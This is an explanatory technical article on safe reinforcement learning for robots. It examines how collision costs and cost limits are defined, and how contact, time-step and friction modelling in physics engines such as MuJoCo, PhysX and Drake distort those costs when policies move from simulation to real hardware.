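# Contact errors in robot simulators and whether learned collision limits hold on real robots

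## Collision costs and why simulators are used to learn them

Many robots learn to move by trial and error in a computer simulation before they run on real hardware. If a robot will work near people or breakable things, its designers want it to do its job while bumping into very little. They measure collisions with a number, called a collision cost, and set a limit on it. The cost comes from a physics engine, the program that computes motion and contact forces in the simulation, such as MuJoCo, PhysX, Bullet or Drake. Every physics engine only approximates what happens when two bodies touch, so a robot can stay within its limit in simulation and exceed it in a real room.

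A robot arm might have to fetch a jar from the back of a cupboard, past the edge of a shelf. Many times a second, a learned rule called the policy, now usually a neural network, turns the arm's joint angles and perhaps a camera image into motor commands. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward, a number that might increase as the gripper nears the jar. This reward doesn't include any penalty for hitting the shelf. The shortest path may well run through the shelf, and an arm that shoves its way past loses at most a little time. So the designers add a cost, say 1 for every time step in which any part of the arm touches the shelf and 0 for every other step.

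Kovač and Farkaš (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm*, built nearly this task: a simulated seven-joint Panda arm reaches for a cube behind an obstacle, with a cost of 1 on collision. They first trained it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that optimizes only reward. The average cost per run was 17.6 when the policy controlled the tip of the arm and 23.8 when it controlled each joint. A version of PPO that also accounts for cost reduced these figures to 11.9 and 17.0 but took longer to learn the task. The paper gives no cost limit, so it shows only that the arm collided less, which is a weaker result than keeping to a limit.

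### Maximising reward under a cost limit

The usual formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states a robot can be in, the actions open to it, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, a method for carrying policies safely from simulation to hardware, write it in what is essentially this form:

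$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at time step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy meets the cost limit $d$ if $C(\pi) \le d$, which the literature calls constraint satisfaction. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$. An arm that leaned on the shelf forever would have a cost of $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. A limit of $d = 1$ therefore allows contact in roughly one time step out of a hundred, with early contacts counting more than late ones.

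The limit applies to an average, so it can permit unsafe individual runs. With no discount and a limit of 5 contact steps per reach, an arm could complete nine reaches without contact, grind against the shelf for 50 steps in the tenth, and still comply. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* that $d = 0$ amounts to perfect satisfaction. Since the cost is never negative, even one run with contact would raise the average above zero. Researchers have also studied limits on the probability of a high total cost and on the average over the worst runs, but the plain average is the common choice.

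Many practitioners subtract a collision penalty from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can know before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the robot learns to collide, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. With a cost limit, the designer specifies the acceptable level directly and the algorithm sets the weight.

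The most common way of finding that weight uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as the price of one unit of cost. The policy maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and after each round of training the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the price, for instance by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

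where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the price starts at zero and the arm shoves past the shelf, touching it for 30 steps per reach where the limit allows 5. The price goes up. It keeps going up until a detour around the shelf, which costs some time and hence some reward, is worth more to the total than the contact it avoids. Once contact falls to 5 steps the price stops rising, and if contact falls further the price comes down again.

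This works reasonably well, at least in simulation, though it can sacrifice much of the reward. Ray and his co-authors tested it on 18 simulated tasks and scored each algorithm relative to plain PPO. Adding the multiplier cut PPO's overshoot of the cost limit to 2.6 percent of plain PPO's, but it also cut the reward to 24 percent. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recomputes the penalty at every update, kept 78 percent of the reward but also 59 percent of the overshoot.

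Errors in the physics engine are more serious than they might look because the multiplier responds only to simulated cost. If avoiding contact takes time or effort, nothing in training pushes the cost below the limit, so the finished policy will tend to sit right at it. A policy at the limit in simulation will exceed it on a real robot if the engine undercounts contact even slightly.

### How a simulator scores a collision

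The CMDP does not specify $c_t$. Designers score a collision by whether the bodies touch, how hard they touch, or how close they come (and how far they overlap).

A contact indicator is the simplest score:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a forbidden contact occurs at step } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best-known example is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the suite of simulated tasks that Ray and his co-authors used for their comparison. Simple robots drive or walk through a cluttered space in MuJoCo, and by default the cost is 1 in any step with an unsafe interaction. Touching a fragile "vase", a fixed pillar or a moving "gremlin" counts the same, however hard the contact.

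*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trains a four-legged robot with a reward that includes the term $-n_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of collisions. Collisions include contacts at the knees and shanks and contact between a foot and a vertical surface, while contact at the base counts as a crash and ends the attempt. The penalty has a fixed weight, with no limit on collisions, and one collision cancels only a thousandth of the reward the robot gets in the same step for perfectly following its commanded forward and sideways velocity. *Agile But Safe* (2024), on fast running among obstacles, uses a much larger penalty of 100 for an undesired collision. The released code of BEHAVIOR, a benchmark for household robots, subtracts 0.1 by default whenever the robot touched anything but the floor in the last step.

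A force score charges for the part of the contact force $F_t$ that exceeds some tolerated level:

$$c_t = \max\big(0,\; \lVert F_t \rVert - F_{\text{lim}}\big).$$

A force score suits robots that have to touch things gently. Menlo, which makes the humanoid robot Asimov, penalises excessive ground reaction forces in training to discourage stomping and protect the real robot from impacts. If we set the threshold near zero and record only whether the force exceeds it, the force score becomes a yes-or-no indicator. Some indicators used in practice are computed this way, so they still depend on the simulated force. For example, *EFGCL* (2026), a method for teaching robots dynamic motions, subtracts 1 for each of 14 links (every leg and body part on its list except the feet) whose vertical contact force is above 0.1.

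A policy can exploit a penalty on contact events or on force magnitudes if either is used alone. *Perceptive Pedipulation with Local Obstacle Avoidance* (2024), which trains a legged robot to manipulate things with one foot while avoiding obstacles, penalises both for this reason. With only a force penalty, the robot could lean on an obstacle very gently and push it aside for a small penalty, and with only an event penalty it could do the same with one short, violent shove. The event threshold for the manipulating foot is 0.001, just high enough to screen out false contacts caused by numerical error. (In a forum post, *Noisy net contact force on uneven mesh terrain*, a user reports that even a cube on uneven terrain produces jittery forces in one simulator.) *PPL* (2025), on crawling through tight spaces, also combines the two penalties, because a binary contact signal gives the learning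 algorithm little information.

Which force the engine reports also matters. The sensor described in Isaac Sim's *Contact Sensor* documentation returns the net contact force on a body, and a designer who cares only about certain objects has to filter for them. If two boards pinched a link of our arm equally hard from opposite sides, the net force would be close to zero. According to its *Rigid collision* guide, Genesis lists every contact separately with its position and its force in newtons, so the pinch would show up.

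A distance score needs no force at all. Let $\phi_t$ be the gap between two bodies, positive when they are apart and negative when they overlap, and let $m$ be a safety margin:

$$c_t = \max\big(0,\; m - \phi_t\big).$$

With $m = 0$ the score is the penetration, the depth by which two simulated bodies overlap. This happens all the time in simulation but hardly at all with real solids. With $m > 0$ the score also penalises too little clearance, before anything touches. *ConCent* (2026), which trains manipulation policies from a single demonstration, uses a similar but binary penalty. It represents objects as clusters of small spheres and passes only the spheres that made contact in the demonstration to the physics engine. For the rest, it computes the distance to the target object and penalises the policy when that distance falls below the sphere's radius. These spheres exert no force, so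 the policy learns to keep them out of the object only through the penalty. The "hazards" in Safety Gym are simpler still. They are circles on the ground with no physical body, and the cost depends only on whether the robot has entered one.

The physics engine must supply a list of contacts or a force to compare with a threshold for an indicator, the size of the force for a force score, and only the positions and shapes of the bodies for a distance score. These quantities are not equally easy to measure on a real robot. Few robots have touch sensors all over, so the usual substitute is to measure the torque at each joint, subtract what a model of the robot predicts for its own weight and motion, and attribute the remainder to outside contact. A load missing from the model then looks like a collision. In *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator*, van Dam, Tulbure and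 colleagues (2022) had to correct for errors in the model to get accurate force estimates from a four-legged robot with an arm, which they tested on hardware, including while it trotted. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) reports much smaller errors, under 0.15 newtons for force and under 13.5 millimetres for position across 100 configurations, but those contacts were simulated.

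A real robot can detect contact and estimate its force, with some error. It can also estimate clearance from cameras or laser scanners, but those estimates have errors too. Rudin's team found that the terrain map their robot built from laser scans was far from perfect, and they lowered the real robot's top speed. Penetration depth can't be measured on a real robot, because a real arm that hits a shelf bends, dents or stops instead of passing into it.

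### Why the training happens in simulation

Learning to avoid collisions by trial and error takes a great many collisions. The Lagrangian method is particularly bad in this respect because it raises the penalty for collisions only while the policy is over the limit. A real arm might break shelves or hit bystanders during training, whereas simulated collisions do no physical damage. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) describes a small walking robot that was trained in the real world, but with an algorithm designed to need few trials, partly because long trial-and-error learning can damage legged machines.

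Simulated experience is also plentiful. Rudin and his co-authors ran 4,096 copies of their robot at once on a single graphics card, with 24 steps per copy between updates and 1,500 updates in all. This produced about 147 million steps, or some 34 days of walking at 50 steps a second, in under 20 minutes. Contact handling takes up much of the simulator's time, so they gained part of this speed by keeping collision shapes only for the feet, shanks, knees and base. Any other part of the robot can pass through an obstacle without producing a contact, so it incurs no collision cost.

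In robot locomotion, at least, training has not mainly moved to real systems. Ray and colleagues expected such a move when they introduced Safety Gym, because the real world, and especially people, would be difficult to simulate. For example, As and colleagues still treat simulation as the normal place to train and ask how to make the trained policy safe when it is first used in the real world.

The obstacle is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on hardware. For a collision limit, the concern is a policy whose cost is at most $d$ under the simulator's dynamics but more than $d$ under the real ones. *SPiDR* assumes that the cost function is the same in both settings and that only the dynamics differ. That seems reasonable for a cost based on distance, but less so for one based on force, which the engine approximates during training and a sensor,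 if there is one, measures on the real robot.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would improve the contact model, the rule the engine uses to compute forces between touching bodies, until simulated collisions resemble real ones. Others doubt that any one simulator will ever be accurate enough, so they use domain randomization, which trains the policy across many simulators with randomly drawn friction, mass and other parameters. A third group trains the policy in simulation and then corrects it with data from the real robot. The last proposal is to define the cost without simulated force, for example by basing it on distance.

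## How physics engines compute the force of a collision

When two solid surfaces press together, their atoms repel each other, and the contact force is the sum of those repulsions. Simulating them for a whole robot would take far too much computation. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that contact models instead reproduce only the effects of contact, which are that bodies don't pass through each other and sliding surfaces lose energy. Many rules will keep bodies apart, and they can assign very different forces to the same collision.

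### One time step

A physics engine advances the simulation in short time steps, usually a few milliseconds or less. In each step it detects which bodies touch, solves for the forces between them, and uses those forces to update every velocity and position, which is called integration.

For each pair of nearby bodies, collision detection produces the gap $\phi$ between them (negative if they overlap), a point on each surface where the force will act, and the force's direction. The usual algorithms handle only convex shapes, those without hollows. According to the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, the engine replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses it. A cupboard loaded as a single mesh would become a solid block, and an arm reaching inside would collide with space that should be empty. The designer has to build the cupboard from separate convex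 panels.

Mistakes at this stage affect every kind of collision cost, including one based on distance. Beker and colleagues cite a benchmark of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test. MuJoCo's contact list can also include pairs of bodies that are close but not yet touching, if the designer sets a detection buffer. These pairs exert no force on each other, but an indicator that only checks whether the list is empty would count them as collisions.

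The hard part is solving for the force. Once the engine has a force $f$, the update is simple. For a link of mass $m$ moving straight at a shelf, most engines compute

$$v^{+} = v + \Big(a + \frac{f}{m}\Big)\Delta t, \qquad \phi^{+} = \phi + v^{+}\,\Delta t.$$

Here $v$ is the rate at which the gap changes (negative while the link approaches), $a$ is the acceleration the link would have without contact, $\Delta t$ is the step length, and the plus sign marks values at the end of the step. In a whole robot, a push at one contact also changes the velocity at the others, so a matrix replaces $1/m$.

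### The Signorini condition

Contact between perfectly rigid bodies follows three rules: the bodies never overlap, they can push but not pull, and no force acts across a gap. Together these make up the Signorini condition:

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad f \ge 0, \qquad \phi f = 0.$$

The condition requires the force to be zero when there is a gap, but at $\phi = 0$ it allows any force from zero upwards. A 1 kg jar presses on its shelf with about 10 newtons. If someone pushes down on it with another 20 newtons, the contact force rises to about 30, but the jar doesn't move and the gap stays at zero. A graph of force against gap therefore has a vertical line at zero. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contact Models in Robotics* that, for this reason, the contact force is not a function of the penetration.

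An engine can still compute the shelf's force on the jar from the other forces on it, because the shelf must push up just hard enough to keep the jar from accelerating downwards. The force of a collision is harder to compute, because a rigid link that hits a rigid shelf has to change its velocity instantly, which would take an infinite force. The impulse, however, is finite. If a link of mass $m$ arrives at speed $v$ and leaves at speed $ev$, the impulse is $(1+e)mv$, where the coefficient of restitution $e$ is 0 for a dead stop and 1 for a perfect bounce.

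A perfectly rigid model has no peak force for a designer to compare with a threshold. To get one, an engine has to treat the contact as slightly soft or divide the impulse by a length of time. Either way, the collision cost depends on a number that the laws of rigid contact don't contain.

### Springs, softened constraints and rigid solvers

The most direct substitute is a spring. The engine lets the bodies overlap to a depth $\delta$ and pushes them apart with a force that depends on this penetration. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, give the law that Drake used at the time:

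$$f = k\,(1 + b\,\dot\delta)\,\delta,$$

with the force never allowed below zero. Here $k$ is the stiffness in newtons per metre, $\dot\delta$ is the rate at which the penetration grows, and $b$ sets how much energy the collision dissipates. The bracket makes the force larger on the way in than on the way out, so the link rebounds more slowly than it arrived. Since $\delta$ multiplies everything, the force starts from zero at first touch.

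Acosta and colleagues observe that roboticists often choose the stiffness to make the simulation run fast, although it could in principle be measured for a given link and shelf. A stiffer spring requires shorter time steps because, with simple (explicit) integration methods, the simulation becomes unstable when $\Delta t$ exceeds about $2/\omega$, where $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$ is the spring's natural frequency. For a 2 kg link, a stiffness of 20,000 N/m allows steps of up to 20 ms, while 2,000,000 N/m allows only 2 ms. Drake's developers have since added a solver that Le Lidec and colleagues place in the same family as MuJoCo's.

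MuJoCo starts from the rigid condition and softens it. The engine first computes a reference acceleration,

$$a_{\text{ref}} = -b\,v - k\,\phi,$$

which would bring an overlap smoothly back to zero, as a damped spring does. (Here $k$ and $b$ produce an acceleration, not a force.) It then adds a regularisation term $R > 0$, which keeps the solver from enforcing this acceleration exactly. The designer controls $R$ through a number $d$ between 0 and 1, and for a single contact the result is approximately

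$$a_{\text{contact}} = d\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\,a, \qquad f = m\,d\,(a_{\text{ref}} - a).$$

As $d$ approaches 1, $R$ shrinks to zero and the contact becomes hard. MuJoCo doesn't allow $d = 1$, but a designer can set $d$ close enough to 1 that the contact looks hard.

The factor $m$ in the force is controversial. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that $R$ represents compliance, the softness of a contact, and so should be a property of the materials. MuJoCo derives it from the inertia of the bodies, which makes the problem easier to solve but, in their view, has no physical justification. If a link became four times heavier and hit the same shelf at the same speed, the peak force and the penetration would both double on a real spring. In MuJoCo, the force quadruples and the penetration stays the same. A jar and a heavy crate also rest at the same depth in a MuJoCo shelf, so a designer can't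 infer from the depth how hard an object is pressing.

Other engines also use MuJoCo's convention. Genesis does, according to its *Rigid constraint model*, and scales the stiffness by inertia so that light and heavy bodies respond alike. Newton, a newer engine that can run MuJoCo's solver, converts a designer's stiffness and damping into MuJoCo's two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio. If either the stiffness or the damping is zero or negative, Newton uses MuJoCo's defaults of 0.02 seconds and 1, according to its *MuJoCo Integration*. A designer who set the damping to zero to get a bouncy contact would get the default contact, which hardly bounces, without any warning.

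Those defaults can determine whether a collision exceeds a force limit. If we treat the default contact as an ideal damped spring with that time constant, a 2 kg link arriving at 0.5 m/s meets its largest force, roughly 100 newtons, at first touch and sinks in by about 3.7 mm. With a time constant of 0.01 seconds, the force rises to 200 newtons and the depth falls to 1.8 mm. A penalty for forces above 150 newtons would apply only to the second collision.

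Bullet and PhysX keep the rigid condition and solve for the impulse. Bodies still overlap because engines normally check for contact only once per step. A link 1 mm from the shelf and moving toward it at 0.5 m/s covers 2.5 mm in a 5 ms step, so it ends up 1.5 mm inside. Moving it back out exactly would require more rounds of collision detection, which Le Lidec and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for robotics. Engines usually apply Baumgarte correction instead, which makes overlapping bodies separate at a speed proportional to the overlap.

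This correction affects the cost. Suppose it removes a fifth of the overlap per step. The link must now move outwards at 0.06 m/s instead of stopping, which raises the impulse from 1 to 1.12 newton-seconds. The extra 12 percent has no physical cause, and it would have been smaller if the link had started the step a little further away. If no motor pushes it back, the link then drifts out of the shelf without any force acting on it. During this drift, an indicator based on overlap counts four more steps of collision, while one based on force counts none.

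Rigid solvers may also stop before they have an accurate answer. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, the default method in both Bullet and PhysX was projected Gauss-Seidel, which goes through the contacts one at a time, adjusts each force while holding the others fixed, and repeats. Acosta and colleagues note that Bullet stops after a fixed number of rounds and relies on Baumgarte correction to reduce the remaining error. Stopping early matters when several contacts affect each other, since a single contact needs only one round. If the solver stops with a tenth of the approach speed left, our link receives an impulse of 0.9 newton-seconds instead of 1, and it sinks another quarter of a millimetre during a 5 ms step. PhysX now has a variant called Temporal Gauss-Seidel. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands and the simulators used to train them, describes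 this variant as dividing the time step into smaller ones as it goes through the rounds.

MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact by arguing that every real material deforms and that engineers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things soft on purpose. They regard both the rigid and the softened models as approximations. This is a good answer to the complaint that soft contact is inherently unphysical, but it doesn't answer the complaint about mass. MuJoCo also omits some of the behavior of soft materials, because it models every object as having recovered its shape before the next contact, even when two collisions happen in quick succession. Soft contact makes a collision limit less reliable when the simulated softness differs from that of the actual arm and shelf.

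### The same bump at two stiffnesses

Suppose a 2 kg link hits the shelf at 0.5 m/s and the contact is a spring without damping (Drake's law with $b = 0$). The spring stops the link when it has absorbed all the kinetic energy, so $\tfrac12 m v^2 = \tfrac12 k\,\delta_{\max}^2$. It follows that

$$\delta_{\max} = v\sqrt{m/k}, \qquad f_{\max} = k\,\delta_{\max} = v\sqrt{km}.$$

The link then bounces back at its original speed. The contact lasts $\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, and the impulse is $2mv$ whatever the stiffness. The last three rows of the table give the total of each kind of collision cost over the whole contact, with the cost added once per millisecond.

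| | $k$ = 20,000 N/m | $k$ = 2,000,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 100 N | 1,000 N |
| Maximum penetration | 5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Duration of contact | 31 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Impulse | 2 N s | 2 N s |
| Contact indicator, summed | about 31 | about 3 |
| Force above 150 N, summed | 0 | about 1,550 N |
| Penetration, summed | about 100 mm | about 1 mm |

The link arrives and leaves at the same speed in both columns, so videos of the two simulations would look almost identical, but only the stiff contact exceeds a threshold of 150 newtons. A policy trained on the soft contact with a force score would learn that bumping the shelf at this speed carries no penalty. If the real shelf behaves like the stiff contact, every such bump would exceed the threshold by 850 newtons.

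The other two costs move in the opposite direction, falling as the contact gets stiffer. If a designer makes the contact a hundred times stiffer, perhaps for realism, the indicator's total falls by a factor of ten and the penetration total by a factor of a hundred. A cost limit that suited the soft simulator would then allow ten times as many bumps under the indicator cost, or a hundred times as many under the penetration cost. No single correction factor works for all three costs, and a designer can't call soft contact safe or unsafe without saying which cost is in use.

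Unlike the force of a bump, the force of a steady push doesn't depend on the shelf's stiffness. If the arm leans on the shelf with a force of 50 newtons, the force is 50 newtons at either stiffness and the contact lasts as long as the arm leans, so neither the indicator nor the force score changes. The penetration does change, from 2.5 mm on the soft shelf to 0.025 mm on the stiff one. An engine can therefore score sustained contact correctly and still get impacts badly wrong.

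Adding a safety margin to the distance score considerably reduces the effect of stiffness. With a margin of 20 mm, the link accumulates a penalty for 40 ms before contact and again after it. The totals become about 1,530 mm on the soft shelf and 860 mm on the stiff one, so the ratio between them falls from a hundred to less than two.

### How the time step changes the cost

A rigid solver has no stiffness to set, but the length of the time step has a similar effect. Let the same 2 kg link stop dead against a rigid shelf. The impulse is $mv$, or 1 newton-second, and the engine reports a force by dividing this by the time step. With 5 ms steps the force is 200 newtons, and with 1 ms steps it is 1,000 newtons, although the link does exactly the same thing. If the steps get shorter still, the reported force grows without limit. (A spring contact behaves better here, since shorter steps bring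 the force closer to a definite value.)

Some training tasks use physics steps so long that the reported force of our collision would fall below the threshold of 150 newtons. Abuelsamen reports that Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs on graphics cards, uses a step of 1/120 of a second for its Shadow Hand task. A rigid solver running at that rate would report 120 newtons. Averaging the force over a fixed window removes the dependence on step length: over 20 ms, the average is 50 newtons with either 5 ms or 1 ms steps. The designer would then have to set the threshold for the average force, which is a poor measure of the peak.

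The time step can also change the stiffness of a soft contact. In September 2026 MuJoCo gained an optional "discrete" integrator, which keeps stiff contacts stable at any step length. A contact too stiff for the step to resolve would rebound on impact, so by default the engine replaces it with the stiffest spring that doesn't bounce at that step length. A shelf specified as very stiff may therefore be softer when simulated with a 5 ms step. With this integrator, the simulated force and torque sensors also report values averaged over one step. MuJoCo's developers describe the feature as new and subject to change.

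Counts of contact steps also depend on timing. If every physics step in contact is counted, leaning on the shelf for a tenth of a second adds 20 to the count with 5 ms steps and 100 with 1 ms steps. Most policies act less often than the physics updates, say every 20 ms, and a designer might check for contact only at those moments. Such a check would always catch the soft bump in the table, which lasts 31 ms, but would miss the stiff one, which lasts 3.1 ms, about five times out of six. Recording whether any contact occurred since the last action avoids the problem, as long as the engine detected the contact.

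Collision detection can miss a contact because it checks where bodies are only at particular instants. A thin, fast object can be on one side of an obstacle at one instant and on the other side at the next. Suppose a link with a 4 mm edge swings at 2 m/s across a wire 2 mm thick. The two overlap for 6 mm of the link's travel, but the link covers 10 mm in a 5 ms step. In about four passes out of ten, they don't overlap at any step, so the link goes through the wire and the indicator, the force score and the penetration are all zero. With 1 ms steps, the link moves only 2 mm at a time and can't skip the wire. A distance score with a 5 mm margin would also register every pass, even with 5 ms steps.

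Methods that compute the exact moment of each collision don't have this weakness. Most robot simulators don't use them because, as Le Lidec and colleagues explain, predicting collisions is intractable in complex scenes. The designer must instead choose a time step short enough for the fastest and thinnest parts, which lengthens training.

The longest time step that works varies widely between engines. Abuelsamen recounts a 2015 comparison by Erez and colleagues, who looked for the longest step at which a simulated hand could hold a capsule without dropping it. That step differed by a factor of 500 across four engines, and was longest in MuJoCo. The researchers had written MuJoCo themselves, and they used a simplified model that may not have suited the engines built for games. Even so, the test showed that if the step is too long, an engine can keep running but simulate a hand that can't hold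 anything.

### What developers disclose about penetration and time steps

A reader would need to know at least the time step and how deeply the bodies overlapped to judge how far any of this distorts a published collision cost. Abuelsamen's survey checked the literature on 15 engines for both. No engine's paper stated a default physics time step, though three gave the step used in a particular experiment. Only two reported a penetration depth, and both were about contact accuracy. The word "penetration" doesn't appear in the Isaac Gym paper. The paper on its successor, Isaac Lab, gives neither a physics time step nor a number of solver rounds for any task. Isaac Lab's contact sensor reports force, duration and average position, but not overlap.

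These counts may make the field look worse than it is, since they don't distinguish values the survey failed to extract from values nobody published. They also cover only papers, and manuals and code can contain more. The depth isn't hard to obtain. MuJoCo records a signed distance for every contact it detects, and NVIDIA's benchmark code for assembly tasks computes the overlap and reduces the reward as the overlap approaches a millimetre.

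The few published penetration depths can't be used to rank the engines, because they come from different tests. In one drop test, a simulated humanoid sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo but stayed above it in Dojo, an engine that enforces rigid contact. Drake's figures are far smaller than MuJoCo's, but they are calculated bounds for a point mass at rest. The figures for a third engine, ComFree-Sim, come from small, simple shapes dropped under their own weight. These differences matter because a heavier or faster body sinks deeper into the same spring, according to the formula $\delta_{\max} = v\sqrt{m/k}$. The depth also depends on the stiffness $k$, which is a chosen setting in a soft engine. Abuelsamen also distinguishes three sources of overlap (the distance travelled during a step, the softness of the contact and the error left by a solver that stops early), and found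 no study that measured which contributes most when a hand grips an object.

Studies that train policies also omit such details. Among 113 papers on learned manipulation with robot hands, Abuelsamen found none that reported how far the hand sank into the object in the simulation used for training. The simulator's name may no longer identify the physics engine, either. Isaac Lab can now run on PhysX or, through Newton, on a version of MuJoCo for graphics cards, and the two make different errors. Anyone reproducing a published force limit therefore needs to know the solver, its contact settings and the time step as well as the simulator's name.

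## How physics engines compute friction and divide force among contacts

A link that scrapes along a shelf meets friction as well as the force that keeps the two apart. Coulomb's law limits the friction to a fixed multiple of the normal force, the part of the contact force that points straight out of the surface:

$$\lVert f_t \rVert \le \mu f_n.$$

Here $f_n$ is the normal force, $f_t$ is the sideways force and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which depends on the two materials. The forces that satisfy the law form a cone around the normal, called the friction cone. If a link presses on the shelf with 50 newtons and $\mu$ is 0.8, friction can reach 40 newtons, which brings the total contact force to $\sqrt{50^2 + 40^2}$, or about 64 newtons. A force score with a threshold of 60 newtons would penalise the link for scraping along the shelf, but not for pressing straight down on it with the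 same 50 newtons.

Coulomb's law leaves the direction of the friction open. The maximum dissipation principle supplies it: of all the friction forces that the law permits, sliding surfaces exert the one that removes energy fastest. This means friction at full strength, directly against the motion:

$$f_t = -\mu f_n \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert},$$

where $v_t$ is the sliding velocity. If the surfaces stick, friction is whatever force, up to the limit, keeps them from sliding.

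### Why the exact problem is hard to solve

At each contact, the bodies separate, stick or slide. The engine can't determine which in advance, because the outcome depends on the velocities at the end of the step, which depend on forces it hasn't computed yet. For a hand that touches an object at 20 points, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations of outcomes, not counting the direction of each slide.

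Two equations cover all the combinations at once:

$$\phi f_n = 0, \qquad \lVert v_t \rVert\,\big(\mu f_n - \lVert f_t \rVert\big) = 0.$$

None of the factors may be negative. The equation on the left comes from the Signorini condition and rules out a force across a gap. The equation on the right requires either that the surfaces don't slide or that friction is at its limit. A set of conditions like these, where at least one of two quantities must be zero, is called a complementarity problem. This one involves the lengths of vectors, so it is a nonlinear complementarity problem, or NCP.

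Contact forces are hard to compute because friction and normal force depend on each other. Beker and colleagues show that if the direction of every slide and the friction limit at every contact were known in advance, the remaining problem would be a convex optimization problem, which standard methods solve reliably. Without that information the problem isn't convex, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in a manageable time as the number of contacts grows. In the 1990s, David Baraff proved that a closely related problem, deciding whether a set of sliding bodies admits finite contact forces, is NP-complete, a class of problems with no known fast general method.

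### Which laws each contact model keeps

Most engines therefore solve an easier problem that leaves out part of the physics. Le Lidec and colleagues classify the models by which of three laws they keep: the Signorini condition, Coulomb's law and the maximum dissipation principle. The NCP keeps all three, while the linear complementarity problem (LCP) keeps only the Signorini condition. The cone complementarity problem (CCP) keeps only Coulomb's law and maximum dissipation. RaiSim, an engine researchers have used to train four-legged robots, uses its own model, which keeps only the Signorini condition and Coulomb's law.

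MuJoCo and Drake use the cone model. Beker and colleagues match the engines PhysX, ODE and DART to versions of the linear model, and they match Bullet to it in part. They warn that such matches are approximate because every engine has many adjustments of its own.

### Too much friction at the corners of a pyramid

The linear model replaces the round cone with a pyramid, usually one with four sides. Instead of limiting the length of the friction force, it limits the force separately along two sideways axes:

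$$|f_x| \le \mu f_n, \qquad |f_y| \le \mu f_n.$$

When both components reach their limits together, the friction force is $\sqrt{2}\,\mu f_n$, about 41 percent more than Coulomb's law permits. For the link that presses with 50 newtons, friction can reach 57 newtons instead of 40, and the total contact force can reach 75 newtons instead of 64. A threshold of 70 newtons would penalise this scrape in simulation, although under Coulomb's law the force would stay below the threshold.

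Large errors of this sort are common, because the maximum dissipation principle puts the friction force at a corner of the pyramid whenever the slide isn't exactly along an axis. The force then doesn't point directly against the motion, so the object veers. Suppose the arm knocks a jar, which slides off at 1 m/s at 30 degrees to one of the axes, with a friction coefficient of 0.8. A real jar would travel 64 mm in a straight line (if it didn't tip over). Under the pyramid, both components of its velocity shrink at the same rate, so the smaller one reaches zero first and the jar finishes its slide parallel to the axis. It stops about 18 mm from the correct place, which can change whether it hits a nearby glass. This error affects every kind of collision cost, including one based on distance, because the simulated jar is in the wrong position.

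Some pyramids make friction too low instead. The version that Beker and colleagues derive limits the sum of the friction components, so friction is correct along the axes but up to 29 percent too low between them. An engine can reduce either error by giving the pyramid more sides, which takes more computation, but not by shortening the time step.

### Contact forces across a gap

The cone model gets the size and direction of friction right, but it ties sliding to separation. While a sliding contact carries any force, the model requires

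$$v_n + \frac{\phi}{\Delta t} = \mu \lVert v_t \rVert,$$

where $v_n$ is the speed at which the bodies separate. Under the exact law the right-hand side would be zero. If the link slides steadily along the shelf, $v_n$ is zero and the gap settles at

$$\phi = \Delta t\,\mu\,\lVert v_t \rVert.$$

With a 5 ms step, a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a sliding speed of 1 m/s, the link floats 4 mm off the shelf while the shelf exerts normal and friction forces on it. A force-based indicator would penalize contact before the bodies touch. A penetration score would stay at zero, however long the scrape lasted. A distance score with a 20 mm margin would fall by a fifth, from 20 mm to 16 mm per step.

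Le Lidec and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether this is a serious problem for robotics. The gap vanishes when a contact sticks, and it shrinks as the time step and sliding speed decrease. With a time step of 1 ms and a sliding speed of 0.1 m/s, the gap is 0.08 mm. A robot that walks without slipping is barely affected, but a collision cost often applies to fast, glancing contact, where the gap is largest.

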